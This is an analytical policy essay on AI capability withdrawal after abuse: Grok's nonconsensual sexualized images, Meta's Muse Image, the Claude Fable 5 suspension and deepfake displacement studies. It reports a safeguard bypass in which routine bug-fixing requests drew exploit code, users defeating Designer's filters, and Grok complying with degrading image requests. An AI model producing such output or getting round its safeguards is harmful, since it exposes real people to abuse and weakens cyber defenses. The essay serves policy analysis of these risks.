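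The British government objected more fundamentally. The prime minister's spokesperson, whom Nolan quotes, said that X had merely made the ability to create illegal pictures "a premium service." Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, called the change "an insult" in DSIT's *Technology Secretary statement on xAI's Grok image generation and editing tool* (2026). Three days later, in *Secretary of State statement to the House of Commons*, Kendall (2026) said that X was "monetising abuse." She also announced that an offense of creating intimate images without consent would come into force and that the government planned to ban nudification apps.

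Kendall was right that X could not justify selling subscribers the ability to make illegal pictures. Charging for access can be reasonable when most uses of a tool are harmless and a payment record would discourage the rest. But X already knew which requests were causing the harm and could have blocked them for everyone, as it did less than a week later. Limiting all image-making to subscribers stopped other users from making harmless edits, while abusers could continue if they paid.

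### The block for all users

On January 14, X announced that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis, even for paying subscribers. X also said it would block users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in countries where doing so was illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok entirely the weekend before.

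Within a week, X had required payment, blocked a class of requests and set a limit by country. It had probably begun to change the filters before the announcement. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire fell from around half at the end of December to below 10% by January 13 and 14. A payment requirement would reduce the number of images, but there is no obvious reason it would change their content so much.

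The block was fairly effective on the public account. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis, though it still put them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. Ofcom called the change "a welcome development" and continued its investigation.

The restriction came too late for most of the people in the pictures. Between December 31 and January 8, Grok's account posted an average of about 490,000 images a day. If 41% were sexualized images of women, the rate the New York Times found, each day of delay allowed roughly 200,000 more of them. X had earlier warnings. According to AI Forensics' timeline, the Grok account apologized for sexualized images of two young girls on December 28, eleven days before the first limit. The group reported in early January that most of the images it had collected were still online. On January 15, 29% of the images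 of children in the CCDH sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

### What Grok still produced

The January block applied to Grok on X, but Grok's own app and website kept making sexual images in private. The website had offered a "spicy mode" for adult content, including full nudity, since August 2025.

Reuters tested Grok just after the announcement, in an investigation that the Irish Examiner republished as *Grok still produces sexualized images*. Nine reporters submitted clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions, often adding that the person had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. In 17 of the 45 mid-January requests it fulfilled, the reporters had said that the pictures would be used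 to degrade the person.

Grok complied with 82% of requests in the first test and 67% in the second. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance, and neither X nor xAI said whether they had changed anything. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex, so the tests don't show how Grok would have handled the worst requests. Even so, a user who wanted to humiliate a colleague could get a picture from the chatbot and post it elsewhere.

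Some images also kept appearing on X. In April, NCOSE (2026), an American group that campaigns against sexual exploitation, cited an NBC News investigation that found dozens of sexual AI images and videos of real people posted there over a month. That is far fewer than the thousands an hour in early January. The figures aren't directly comparable, because reporters searching for examples will miss many, but the mass public posting had clearly ended.

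People continued to make sexualized deepfakes privately, though nobody has measured how many. In June, WIRED's *Grok Is Still Hosting Sexualized Deepfakes of Famous Women* (2026) reported that people had used Grok's video and image generator to make explicit pictures of celebrities and at least one politician. Some pictures showed a giant man holding women against their will. xAI removed the links that the magazine had found, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026), but this did not prevent users from making new pictures.

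The block therefore largely stopped people from using Grok to embarrass a woman under her own post, but those who just wanted the picture could often still get it by opening a different window.

### Where Ofcom's investigation stands

By mid-October, nine months after the investigation began, the regulator Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law, according to its latest update, *Monitoring X's response to hate and terror content, and Grok investigation latest* (2026). Ofcom has narrowed the case to X's duty to protect people in Britain from illegal content, which includes intimate images shared without consent and sexual images of children (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026).

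Ofcom set aside the separate question of whether X kept children away from pornography. It had discovered that accounts without a confirmed adult age could see some restricted material in certain circumstances. X fixed the problem, which was not directly related to the Grok reports, and Ofcom has made no finding on it. If Ofcom concludes that X probably failed in its remaining duties, it will issue a provisional decision and let X respond before making a final one. Ofcom said it aimed to publish another update before the end of 2026. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of X's qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

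The investigation covers X but not Grok's own app and website. In February, Ofcom explained in *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (2026) that the law generally doesn't apply to images a chatbot makes without searching the internet, unless they are pornographic or users can share them with each other through the service. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok. It was still considering whether xAI had adequate age checks for pornography.

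AI Forensics had described a similar gap in European Union law and warned that it would encourage xAI to restrict harmful capabilities on X but keep them on its own website. xAI did roughly that, although nobody outside the company knows whether the law was the reason. Another possible reason is that the pictures caused much more public embarrassment on X, where everyone could see them.

Kendall had told Parliament in January that the investigation must not take "months and months." In October Ofcom's chair, Sir Ian Cheshire, partly defended its pace, telling the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *The work of Ofcom* (2026) hearing that the regulator had not known what Grok had done until it investigated. He also named X as an early example of a company that had changed its behavior. Both may be true, but the threat of a fine evidently changed X's product long before Ofcom could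 determine whether X deserved one.

### Critics close a Meta feature

Meta launched an image generator called Muse Image on July 7, 2026. One feature let users create pictures from other people's public Instagram accounts by typing their account names (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*). Meta turned the feature on by default, so anyone with a public account who objected had to find the setting and turn it off.

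The people who organized against Meta's AI image feature were those it could depict. The actor Hannah Einbinder urged Instagram users to opt out. On July 9 the actors' union SAG-AFTRA did the same, and said only a clear choice to opt in would be acceptable. Meta removed the feature on July 10, saying it had "missed the mark," according to *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (The Straits Times, 2026). The union welcomed the decision.

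Meta withdrew the feature after three days, without waiting for users to flood Instagram with degrading pictures. The critics who wanted it gone succeeded by arguing in public rather than by abusing it. This is the counterspeech that the heckler's veto rule is supposed to encourage. Other critics may conclude from Meta's decision that complaints work, but a developer has no reason to discourage complaints as good as this one.

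### Did any of the abusers want a shutdown?

The cases differ in how quickly the developer acted, what the users seem to have wanted, and whether they needed a trick to get the harmful output.

| Case | Time before the developer acted | Sign that users wanted a shutdown? | Trick needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | About 16 hours | Possibly, as a trophy | Hardly: it repeated text on request |
| ElevenLabs | About a week | No | No |
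| Designer | Days after the images went viral | No | Yes |
| Sora (King) | 16 days | No | No |
| Grok on X | 8 days to the payment limit, 14 to the block | No | No |
| Muse Image | 3 days | Yes, but from critics | No abuse reported |

Tay comes closest to a case where a shutdown rewarded the attackers. The 4chan users had made Microsoft look foolish, and shutting Tay down made the story bigger and funnier. But there is little evidence that they set out to get Tay shut down, and many might have preferred to keep playing with it. The artists who leaked an earlier version of Sora in 2024 also prompted a shutdown, though they had asked for better treatment.

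In the other four cases of abuse, the users lost something when the developer acted. The people making hateful recordings had to pay, the Telegram group lost its prompts, the users mocking King lost him as a subject, and the Grok users lost their public audience. In the earlier model, these users resembled the forum far more than the illustrators, so a developer would have been wrong to hold back for fear of rewarding them.

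These cases don't prove that attacks meant to force a shutdown are rare, because they are only the famous ones and a group that wanted a shutdown would have good reason to hide it. But they do show that the danger remains mostly theoretical for chat, voice and image tools, while the danger of acting too slowly is well documented. Grok's users had already collected millions of pictures by the time X blocked the requests, and the block didn't remove the pictures they had.

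### Faulty design or determined abuse?

The table's last column helps distinguish a bad design from a sound product that people misuse. If users need weeks to find words that defeat a filter, the developer has at least tried to stop them. But it is hard to call a request an attack if simply asking for the harmful result produces it.

Grok was the clearest failure of design. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked, without users having to get around any safeguards. Reuters gave the same or nearly the same prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all of them refused, which shows that image tools in general did not have this problem. xAI had chosen, or at least accepted, a product that complied with requests its competitors' products refused. In *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* (2026), the law firm Simmons & Simmons expects Ofcom to ask why X did not build in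 the January limits from the beginning.

Sora's treatment of King was also a design choice, but a more defensible one. Films, novels and cartoons routinely depict the dead without permission, and requiring every estate's consent would let families block honest criticism. OpenAI had good reasons to allow videos of King, but it should have expected racist ones. It could have tried to block demeaning depictions of him while allowing ordinary ones, although a filter could not easily distinguish mockery from satire.

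ElevenLabs gave free users a tool that could copy almost anyone's voice, with no effective check that the person had agreed. Here too, abuse was the obvious use of an unprotected feature. Restricting it to paying users made abusers slightly easier to trace but didn't solve the main problem, because ElevenLabs still had no way to establish consent. Muse Image also lacked an effective consent check, and Meta removed the feature before abusers could exploit that weakness.

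A coordinated group set out to corrupt Tay, as Lee said, and Microsoft had prepared for other kinds of abuse. But the attack did not need to be sophisticated, because Tay would repeat any sentence on command. Microsoft could have blocked that command in minutes, though Tay would still have learned from whoever talked to it. Taking Tay offline was sensible because the experiment was less than a day old and few people depended on it.

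Designer comes closest to a reasonable product under determined attack, because it had filters and people spent weeks competing to find ways past them. Microsoft had less excuse if Jones's warning was accurate, but OpenAI disputed the warning. Microsoft closed the gaps that the abusers had found and left everything else in place, so the people competing gained nothing except filters that were harder to bypass. This response was much narrower than Anthropic's later suspension of Fable 5.

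## What happened when Claude Fable 5 was suspended over a reported bypass?

In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models because researchers had found a way around the safeguards of one of them, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so everyone lost Fable 5 for nineteen days. The case tests the rule that one reported bypass is enough to remove a model from all users, which organized abusers could exploit. It doesn't show what happens when a developer gives in to such abusers, because the researchers worked for Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and were testing the model, not abusing it.

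### Launched on Tuesday, offline by Friday night

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers that blocked risky cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a program that lets selected organizations use Anthropic's models to find and repair software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits such flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities, so preventing their misuse depended heavily on its safeguards.

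Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws by making what were essentially routine bug-fixing requests. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other companies.

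The White House then asked the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, to check Amazon's work. The agency concluded that users could remove the safeguards, according to eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington*.

On Friday, June 12, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A person familiar with the company said it had 90 minutes. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, and Lutnick warned of criminal and civil penalties. By 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone, because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Its older models stayed available.

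The shutdown affected people who had no part in the dispute. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned clients that their own software might call the model automatically and could therefore stop working, even if all their staff were American.

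On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

### How serious was the bypass?

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that administration officials described the bypass as a broad failure and said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more advanced model's full hacking abilities.

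Anthropic called the bypass narrow. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the order, it said the demonstration it had seen found a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later tested eight other models on the one exploit demonstration in Amazon's report, and all eight could reproduce it. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, a much less capable model, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model that the US government can't recall with an export order.

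This comparison is strong evidence that the answers Amazon obtained were not dangerous in themselves, since an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. But it doesn't rule out that someone could have used the technique to get more than Amazon did. A gap in Fable 5's safeguards is more worrying than the same gap in Haiku 4.5's because Fable 5 has much more dangerous abilities, so an official could reasonably have treated a small bypass as a warning of a larger one.

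The government, however, has published no evidence that the bypass led any further. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only the restricted Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks, and that Amazon was not claiming otherwise. Anthropic says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, later examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong." That assessment is compatible with the NSA's reported conclusion, because very strong safeguards can still have a flaw, but it is harder to reconcile with the claim that the flaw exposed everything.

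The only suggestion of organized abuse came from the news site Semafor, which reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that Semafor could not establish what this suspicion was based on. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

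The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic was willing to fix the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix or withdraw the model. Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after they had spent hours asking for cooperation. A source close to Anthropic said that the first call contained no details, only a request to pull the model, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

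Mistrust between Anthropic and the government had been growing. A couple of weeks earlier, the government had threatened export controls after learning that Anthropic had given a previous Mythos model to a foreign company that officials linked to China, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had revoked the foreign company's access when asked. Anthropic said the government had explicitly approved the release of Fable 5, but an official complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

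### The case that the order hurt defenders

Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advises the Commerce Department on technical matters, read the research after Anthropic sent it to her privately. She believed she was the only outside expert who had. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by Luta Security, which she founded, she explains that the researchers had used code with known flaws and code in which they had planted new ones. The model's output helped them test whether repairs worked. Moussouris did not consider this a bypass, because people who defend computer systems repair flawed code and check the repairs every day.

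She argued that Anthropic could not remove this ability without making the model worse for defenders. Attackers and defenders both need to find the flaw, but defenders also have to fix it, test the fix and get it to the software's users. A blanket ban takes a good tool from defenders, while a determined attacker can switch to a foreign or open-weight model.

Moussouris had seen a similar problem with export rules before. In 2013, the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which countries coordinate export controls on weapons and technology with military uses, added controls on "intrusion software." The wording was so broad that it also covered reporting flaws and responding to attacks across borders. She was one of the American experts who spent years negotiating exemptions for this defensive work.

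Many of her colleagues agreed. Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to lift the order. When SC Media covered it, the letter had 126 signatures, including those of security chiefs, company founders and a former NSA official responsible for AI. The signatories argued that models like Mythos were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good."

The letter had critics within the profession. Davi Ottenheimer, who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who cofounded an AI security startup, found the letter's claims contradictory and pointed out that most defenders had no access to Mythos anyway. They identify a real tension, because defenders lose little from a three-week suspension unless the model is much better than its competitors, in which case the public might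 also lose more if attackers get hold of it.

The defenders' argument is strongest when limited to what Amazon obtained, because weaker models could do that work too. The order therefore did very little to stop attackers from doing it, and it also took Fable 5 away from people using it for programming, research and everything else. The suspension probably did real but modest harm to defense, since many defenders could have continued with Claude Opus 4.8 or a competitor's model. The signatories did not measure how many flaws went unrepaired during that time.

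### The demand for perfect safeguards

During the negotiations, officials reportedly insisted that Anthropic build safeguards that nobody could bypass. Herrera and Nolan note that many AI security experts think every current model can be jailbroken in some way, with no known technical fix. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. Its own staff, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and outside companies had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch without finding one.

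Anthropic aimed to make any bypass either narrow or very hard to find, and to use monitoring to catch people who exploited one. It objected that recalling a model over one narrow bypass would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers if the same standard applied to everyone. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying so, but independent testers agree with the technical point. AI Village, a group that runs public contests in attacking AI models, helped draft the open letter. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* says that safeguards have repeatedly failed at the group's own events, and that no government could consistently apply a standard of perfect resistance.

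If every model fails a standard, officials can choose which developer to punish. Justice Black raised a similar objection to Chicago's disorderly conduct ordinance in *Gregory*. The Commerce Department restricted only Anthropic's models. Yet CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reports that OpenAI's Daybreak offered similar help finding and repairing flaws.

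An administration official explained the difference by saying that no other model on the market had reached the level of Mythos, and that any future model that did would also have to go through the government before its release. This test is more sensible than requiring perfect resistance because it depends on how much damage the model could do. The government did not apply it only to Anthropic, since OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models also went through a government-mandated preview before their wider release in July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. But officials had not published the threshold, so developers could not check their own models against it.

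### Who gains if one bypass is enough?

The hypothetical illustrators who want an image tool shut down had to flood it with vile pictures, at a cost of 30, and hope the developer would give in. If one reported bypass were enough to close a model, they would only need to find a weakness and tell the right official, and withdrawal would be almost certain. If finding a bypass cost them 5, the attack would be worthwhile even if they valued the shutdown at only 10.

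They would also face almost no risk of punishment. Developers want people to find and report weaknesses, so they can't ban or sue everyone who does. Someone who reports a bypass to get a model closed behaves exactly like someone who wants the bypass fixed. In the earlier model, the threat of punishment could deter attackers who want the capability gone, but under this rule the developer would have no attackers to punish.

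People other than activists could also use such a rule. A competitor could search for a bypass in the week of a rival's launch, as could an investor betting that the rival's share price will fall, or a foreign government working through a friendly researcher. None of them would have to harm anyone or even break the developer's rules, if the developer invites outside testing. Nothing suggests that Amazon had such a motive. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and it reported the problem to the company first.

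Criminals who want a model's output would keep the bypass secret, since reporting it would get the model withdrawn. The rule would therefore tend to remove models whose weaknesses honest people had found, while those with weaknesses known only to criminals stayed available.

The order could also make honest people less willing to report problems. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it might discourage AI companies from being open with the government. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* makes a similar point about companies that share test results with officials, and recommends that the threshold for government review not depend on what companies volunteer. An Amazon engineer said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched."

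Administration officials would probably say that they never adopted this rule. They complained that Anthropic had dismissed a warning, and told Fox Business that deeper engagement could have avoided the order. A rule requiring developers to respond seriously to credible reports would be much harder to exploit, because a developer could keep its model online by investigating and repairing the weakness. But the rule would have to allow time for the repair. Anthropic had 90 minutes before the order, and it needed more than two weeks to settle the matter with the government.

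### The settlement

Anthropic worked with officials to train a new classifier that blocks Amazon's specific technique in over 99% of cases, though not all, and sends blocked requests to the older Opus 4.8. If 1% of attempts still succeeded and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 300 times would have about a 95% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic's monitoring might detect that many attempts, however, and the company says any answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

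The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. Anthropic did block the technique, but she was right that doing so would weaken the model. Within days of Fable 5's return, users complained that it had become worse at coding tasks. Anthropic promised to get better at telling misuse from legitimate work.

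Anthropic agreed to give designated government partners earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security. Officials can test the models and their safeguards before broad release, with help from Anthropic's staff. The company will also notify the government of significant jailbreaks, set aside computing power for government testing and work with other companies on a common scale of jailbreak severity. In his letter lifting the controls, Lutnick added that Anthropic would report malicious activity and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organizations.

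Earlier testing is probably the most useful part of the agreement, because it lets the government object before millions of people depend on a model. It would not have prevented this dispute by itself, since the government had already helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. The settlement also doesn't show that the bypass was dangerous, because Anthropic had good reason to settle even if it was right. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, which open hostility with the administration could have disrupted.

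### Was the order a heckler's veto?

Unlike in the Grok and Sora cases, a government forced this withdrawal. The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Lutnick relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users from certain countries, yet barred nationals of every foreign country. Export law traditionally covers handing over a technology, such as a program's source code, but a person who types a question into Fable 5 receives an answer and never sees the model's parameters. The Commerce Department could reply that foreign companies can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers, as Anthropic has warned.

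In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless sets out the best case for the order. Export controls have always covered software and knowledge as well as physical goods. If officials believed that a bypass gave foreigners dangerous abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical argument later. This makes sense when a few days' delay could allow a disaster, but less sense when eight other models that stay online offer the same help.

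On June 23 the company Legion Legaltech sued the government, arguing among other things that Fable 5 and its output are "informational materials," which American sanctions law protects from some controls. The government lifted the order a week later. It is still unsettled whether a model's output is speech, and therefore whether the order suppressed any speech.

Even if it did, the order was not a heckler's veto, because no hostile audience threatened disorder to get Fable 5 closed. The foreign military users whom Lutnick feared would have wanted the model's output, so the shutdown would have thwarted them. The order is closer to the leaflet ban in *Schneider*, where a city took something lawful from everyone because a few people might misuse it. Preventing a cyberattack on a bank is a far better reason for a ban than preventing litter, but the government still had to show that the ban would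 make the attack less likely.

The heckler's veto cases are more useful as a guide to what officials should try first. Police must make reasonable efforts to control a crowd before they remove the speaker. Here, the government could have asked Anthropic to send more coding requests to Opus 4.8 until the new classifier was ready. Requests that Fable 5 blocked already went to Opus 4.8, so the change would probably have been quick. It would have annoyed programmers for two weeks but left Fable 5 available for everything else. Anthropic might have refused, and if Sacks's account is right, it refused any repair. But officials had known about the bypass for roughly a day when they issued the order.

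Courts also distrust the heckler's veto because officials can use the threat of disorder as an excuse to silence someone they dislike. Senator Mark Warner, who supports restrictions on some AI exports, questioned whether security was the real motive, given the administration's open hostility toward Anthropic. Sacks denied that the order was related to the company's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. The Washington Post reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, which suggests that the security concern was sincere, but also that some officials wanted the order before Amazon found anything.

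The Atlantic Council article proposes requiring the government to make a written finding of "broad, ongoing harm" before it suspends a model, show the finding to Congress within 48 hours, and renew the order after thirty days. The thirty-day limit would not have helped here, because the suspension lasted only nineteen days. Because the harm would have to be already under way, officials also could not suspend a model to prevent a first attack. But a written finding would have forced officials to state whether the bypass gave attackers anything unavailable from another model, and Anthropic could have challenged their answer.

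## Does withdrawal stop the abuse, and what do other users lose?

Withdrawing a capability usually reduces abuse on the product itself, but determined abusers can often switch to another tool. Withdrawal prevents the most harm when few other tools have the capability, or when most abusers are too casual to look for a replacement. Everyone with an honest use for the capability also loses it. A filter blocks fewer honest requests than a full withdrawal does, but when honest requests greatly outnumber malicious ones, even an accurate filter blocks more honest requests than malicious ones.

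### When is a restriction worth its cost?

Anderljung and Hazell call this problem the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff." Suppose misuse of a tool does a total harm of H, and legitimate use has a total value of V. A restriction removes a share m of the harm and a share u of the value. It does more good than damage if mH is greater than uV, or equivalently if:

(H / V) × (m / u) > 1

H/V is the value ratio and m/u is the targetedness ratio. Anderljung and Hazell invert the targetedness ratio at one point in their text, but their equation uses it as given here.

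Suppose an image tool does ten times as much good as harm, so H/V is 0.1. Closing the tool removes all the harm and all the value. The result is 0.1, so closing it is a mistake. A filter that removes 60% of the harm and 2% of the value has a targetedness ratio of 30 and a result of 3, so it is worth having. But an app built to undress people in photos, such as DeepNude, does more harm than good, so closing it passes the test even though closure isn't targeted. Anderljung and Hazell write that reducing the value of such a system to zero is "a blessing, not a curse."

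The two totals should include effects on people who never use the tool. Preventing misuse can make legitimate use more valuable, as spam filters did for email. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in stopping it. But if academics lose access to a model, the public loses some of its ability to find out what is wrong with the model.

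Withdrawing a capability is only one way to intervene. Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain. An abuser gets the capability, uses it in a way that hurts someone, and then may face consequences. With a degrading picture, for example, the developer can refuse to make it, a social network can stop it from spreading, and the police can pursue whoever made it. Anderljung and Hazell prefer to act at the later stages where possible, because by then people know what the abuser made and how they used it. Earlier, a developer that sees only the question "how would someone break into this network?" can't tell whether an attacker or the network's administrator is asking.

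They would restrict the capability itself when the later measures work badly, when the harm is very large, or when the restriction barely affects honest users. Sexual images of real people often meet the first condition, since nobody can reliably delete a picture once strangers have copied it. Developers can also make the later measures work better without refusing requests. An invisible watermark helps a social network recognize a generated picture, and a log of who made it helps the police.

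In this calculation, m should include only the harm that withdrawal prevents, not every request that the developer blocks. If a blocked abuser makes the same picture with another tool, the woman in the picture is no better off, even though the developer's logs record a successful block.

### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

Sexual deepfakes provide some of the best evidence on displacement, because several of the places where abusers make and share them have been shut down. When Reddit banned its deepfake community in 2018, many members moved to a new site called MrDeepfakes, according to *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). The site opened within about a week of the ban, became one of the largest of its kind, and closed in May 2025 after a company it depended on withdrew its service. A week before it closed, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, which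 makes it a federal crime to publish such images without consent.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied what happened next on three other sites: the forum 4chan and two large pornography sites that they chose not to name. For each site, they estimated what would have happened if the act had failed and MrDeepfakes had stayed open. They did this by combining sections for other kinds of pornography into a mixture whose activity had closely matched the deepfake section's before the two events. They treated any later difference between the deepfake section and the mixture as the effect.

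Activity went up after the House vote. Over the next 23 weeks, the deepfake section of the first unnamed site gained an average of 737 more posts a week than expected, and 111 more newly active contributors. The section for AI-generated images on the second site gained 103 more posts a week than expected, and 4chan's board for adult requests gained about 3,300 more. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read a sample of 1,000 posts that opened threads on the 4chan board and found that 86% asked for fake sexual images of real people. Many of the targets were the posters' girlfriends, wives, coworkers or classmates.

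The results are less uniform than these figures suggest. On the second site, posts tagged "fakes" didn't change significantly, and posts tagged "celebrities" fell slightly, possibly by chance. On the first site, the increase began in March, well before the vote. 4chan was offline for eleven days in April, which makes its figures harder to interpret.

The extra posts also probably did not come mainly from people who had left MrDeepfakes. That site had about 49,000 posts in its seven years, roughly 130 a week, and the weekly increase on the first unnamed site alone was more than five times that. Some people who had only watched on MrDeepfakes may have started to post, but better AI tools were probably also bringing in new people everywhere. The study is therefore strong evidence that the closure and the new law did not reduce this kind of abuse overall, and weaker evidence that they moved it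 to other sites. Closing a site where people share pictures also differs from closing a tool that makes them, although abusers can replace either.

### The nudification services

The tools themselves have been just as hard to suppress. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 websites that undress people in photos, and has since sued others (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*). Yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) found that ten of the leading services received more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4% more than six months earlier. Visits to one of them, Clothoff, were more than double their monthly average from the previous winter and spring.

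In March 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies online extremism and abuse, found 181 "nudify" websites with about 40 million visitors a month. Its *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026) compares this with Graphika's count of 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers in 2023, and the institute concludes that the market has grown. It probably has, but the comparison doesn't prove it, because the later count covered five times as many sites.

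Nudification apps can quickly become available again in app stores. The institute easily found them in Apple's and Google's stores in March 2026 but could no longer find them with the same searches in June. In October, *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (Tech Transparency Project, 2026) reported that test accounts for a 13-year-old boy had access to 135 of them. Some apps still worked on testers' phones after the stores had removed them. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites, including apps that look like harmless tools until someone installs them.

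These services survive partly because they don't need a large AI company's permission. Operators typically build them on image models that anyone can download, such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. Since late 2022, researchers have found nearly 35,000 downloadable add-ons that teach such a model to reproduce a particular real person. A developer that closes its own image tool removes none of these models or add-ons. Abusers can also switch to these services cheaply, since many offer a few free pictures and some then charge about a dollar each.

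### Does a little extra effort stop most people?

Some abusers do give up, however. Anderljung and Hazell argue that a restriction can be worthwhile even if skilled people get around it, because it still reduces the number of people who can do harm. They are writing about chemical weapons, where one fewer attacker matters a great deal, but the argument may apply even better to impulsive abuse. Someone who would type a cruel request under a colleague's photo might not install an app, pay for credits and upload the photo.

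The aftermath on X gives some support for this. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and the end of March 2026. Most came between late December and January 11. After Grok had apparently stopped complying, the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. But the surge had begun to fade before X's full block on January 14, as news coverage peaked. Nobody tracked what else these users tried.

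In 2015, Reddit banned several communities for harassment, including one that mocked fat people and a racist one called CoonTown. *You Can't Stay Here* (Chandrasekharan et al., 2017) tracked members of those two communities, though only within Reddit. It analyzed more than 100 million posts and comments and compared the members with similar users whom the bans had not affected. More members than expected stopped using their accounts. Those who stayed used at least 80% less hate speech, and the communities they moved to did not become noticeably more hateful.

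This is a success, though a limited one for the wider internet. Some members moved to a rival site, Voat, and the study's main figures do not include what they wrote there. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro call the research on such bans mixed, because other studies found that people carried on in less visible places.

The 2018 closure of two large American sex-advertising services had a worse outcome. After Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking, Craigslist shut its personal ads and federal authorities seized Backpage. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro summarize a study by Zeng, Danaher and Smith (2022), who found no apparent effect on prostitution arrests or violence against women. Within months, advertisements and visits increased significantly on foreign sites outside the reach of American law. Much of the difference from Reddit may be explained by motive, since people who sell sex for a living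 have a much stronger reason to find a replacement than people who insult strangers for fun.

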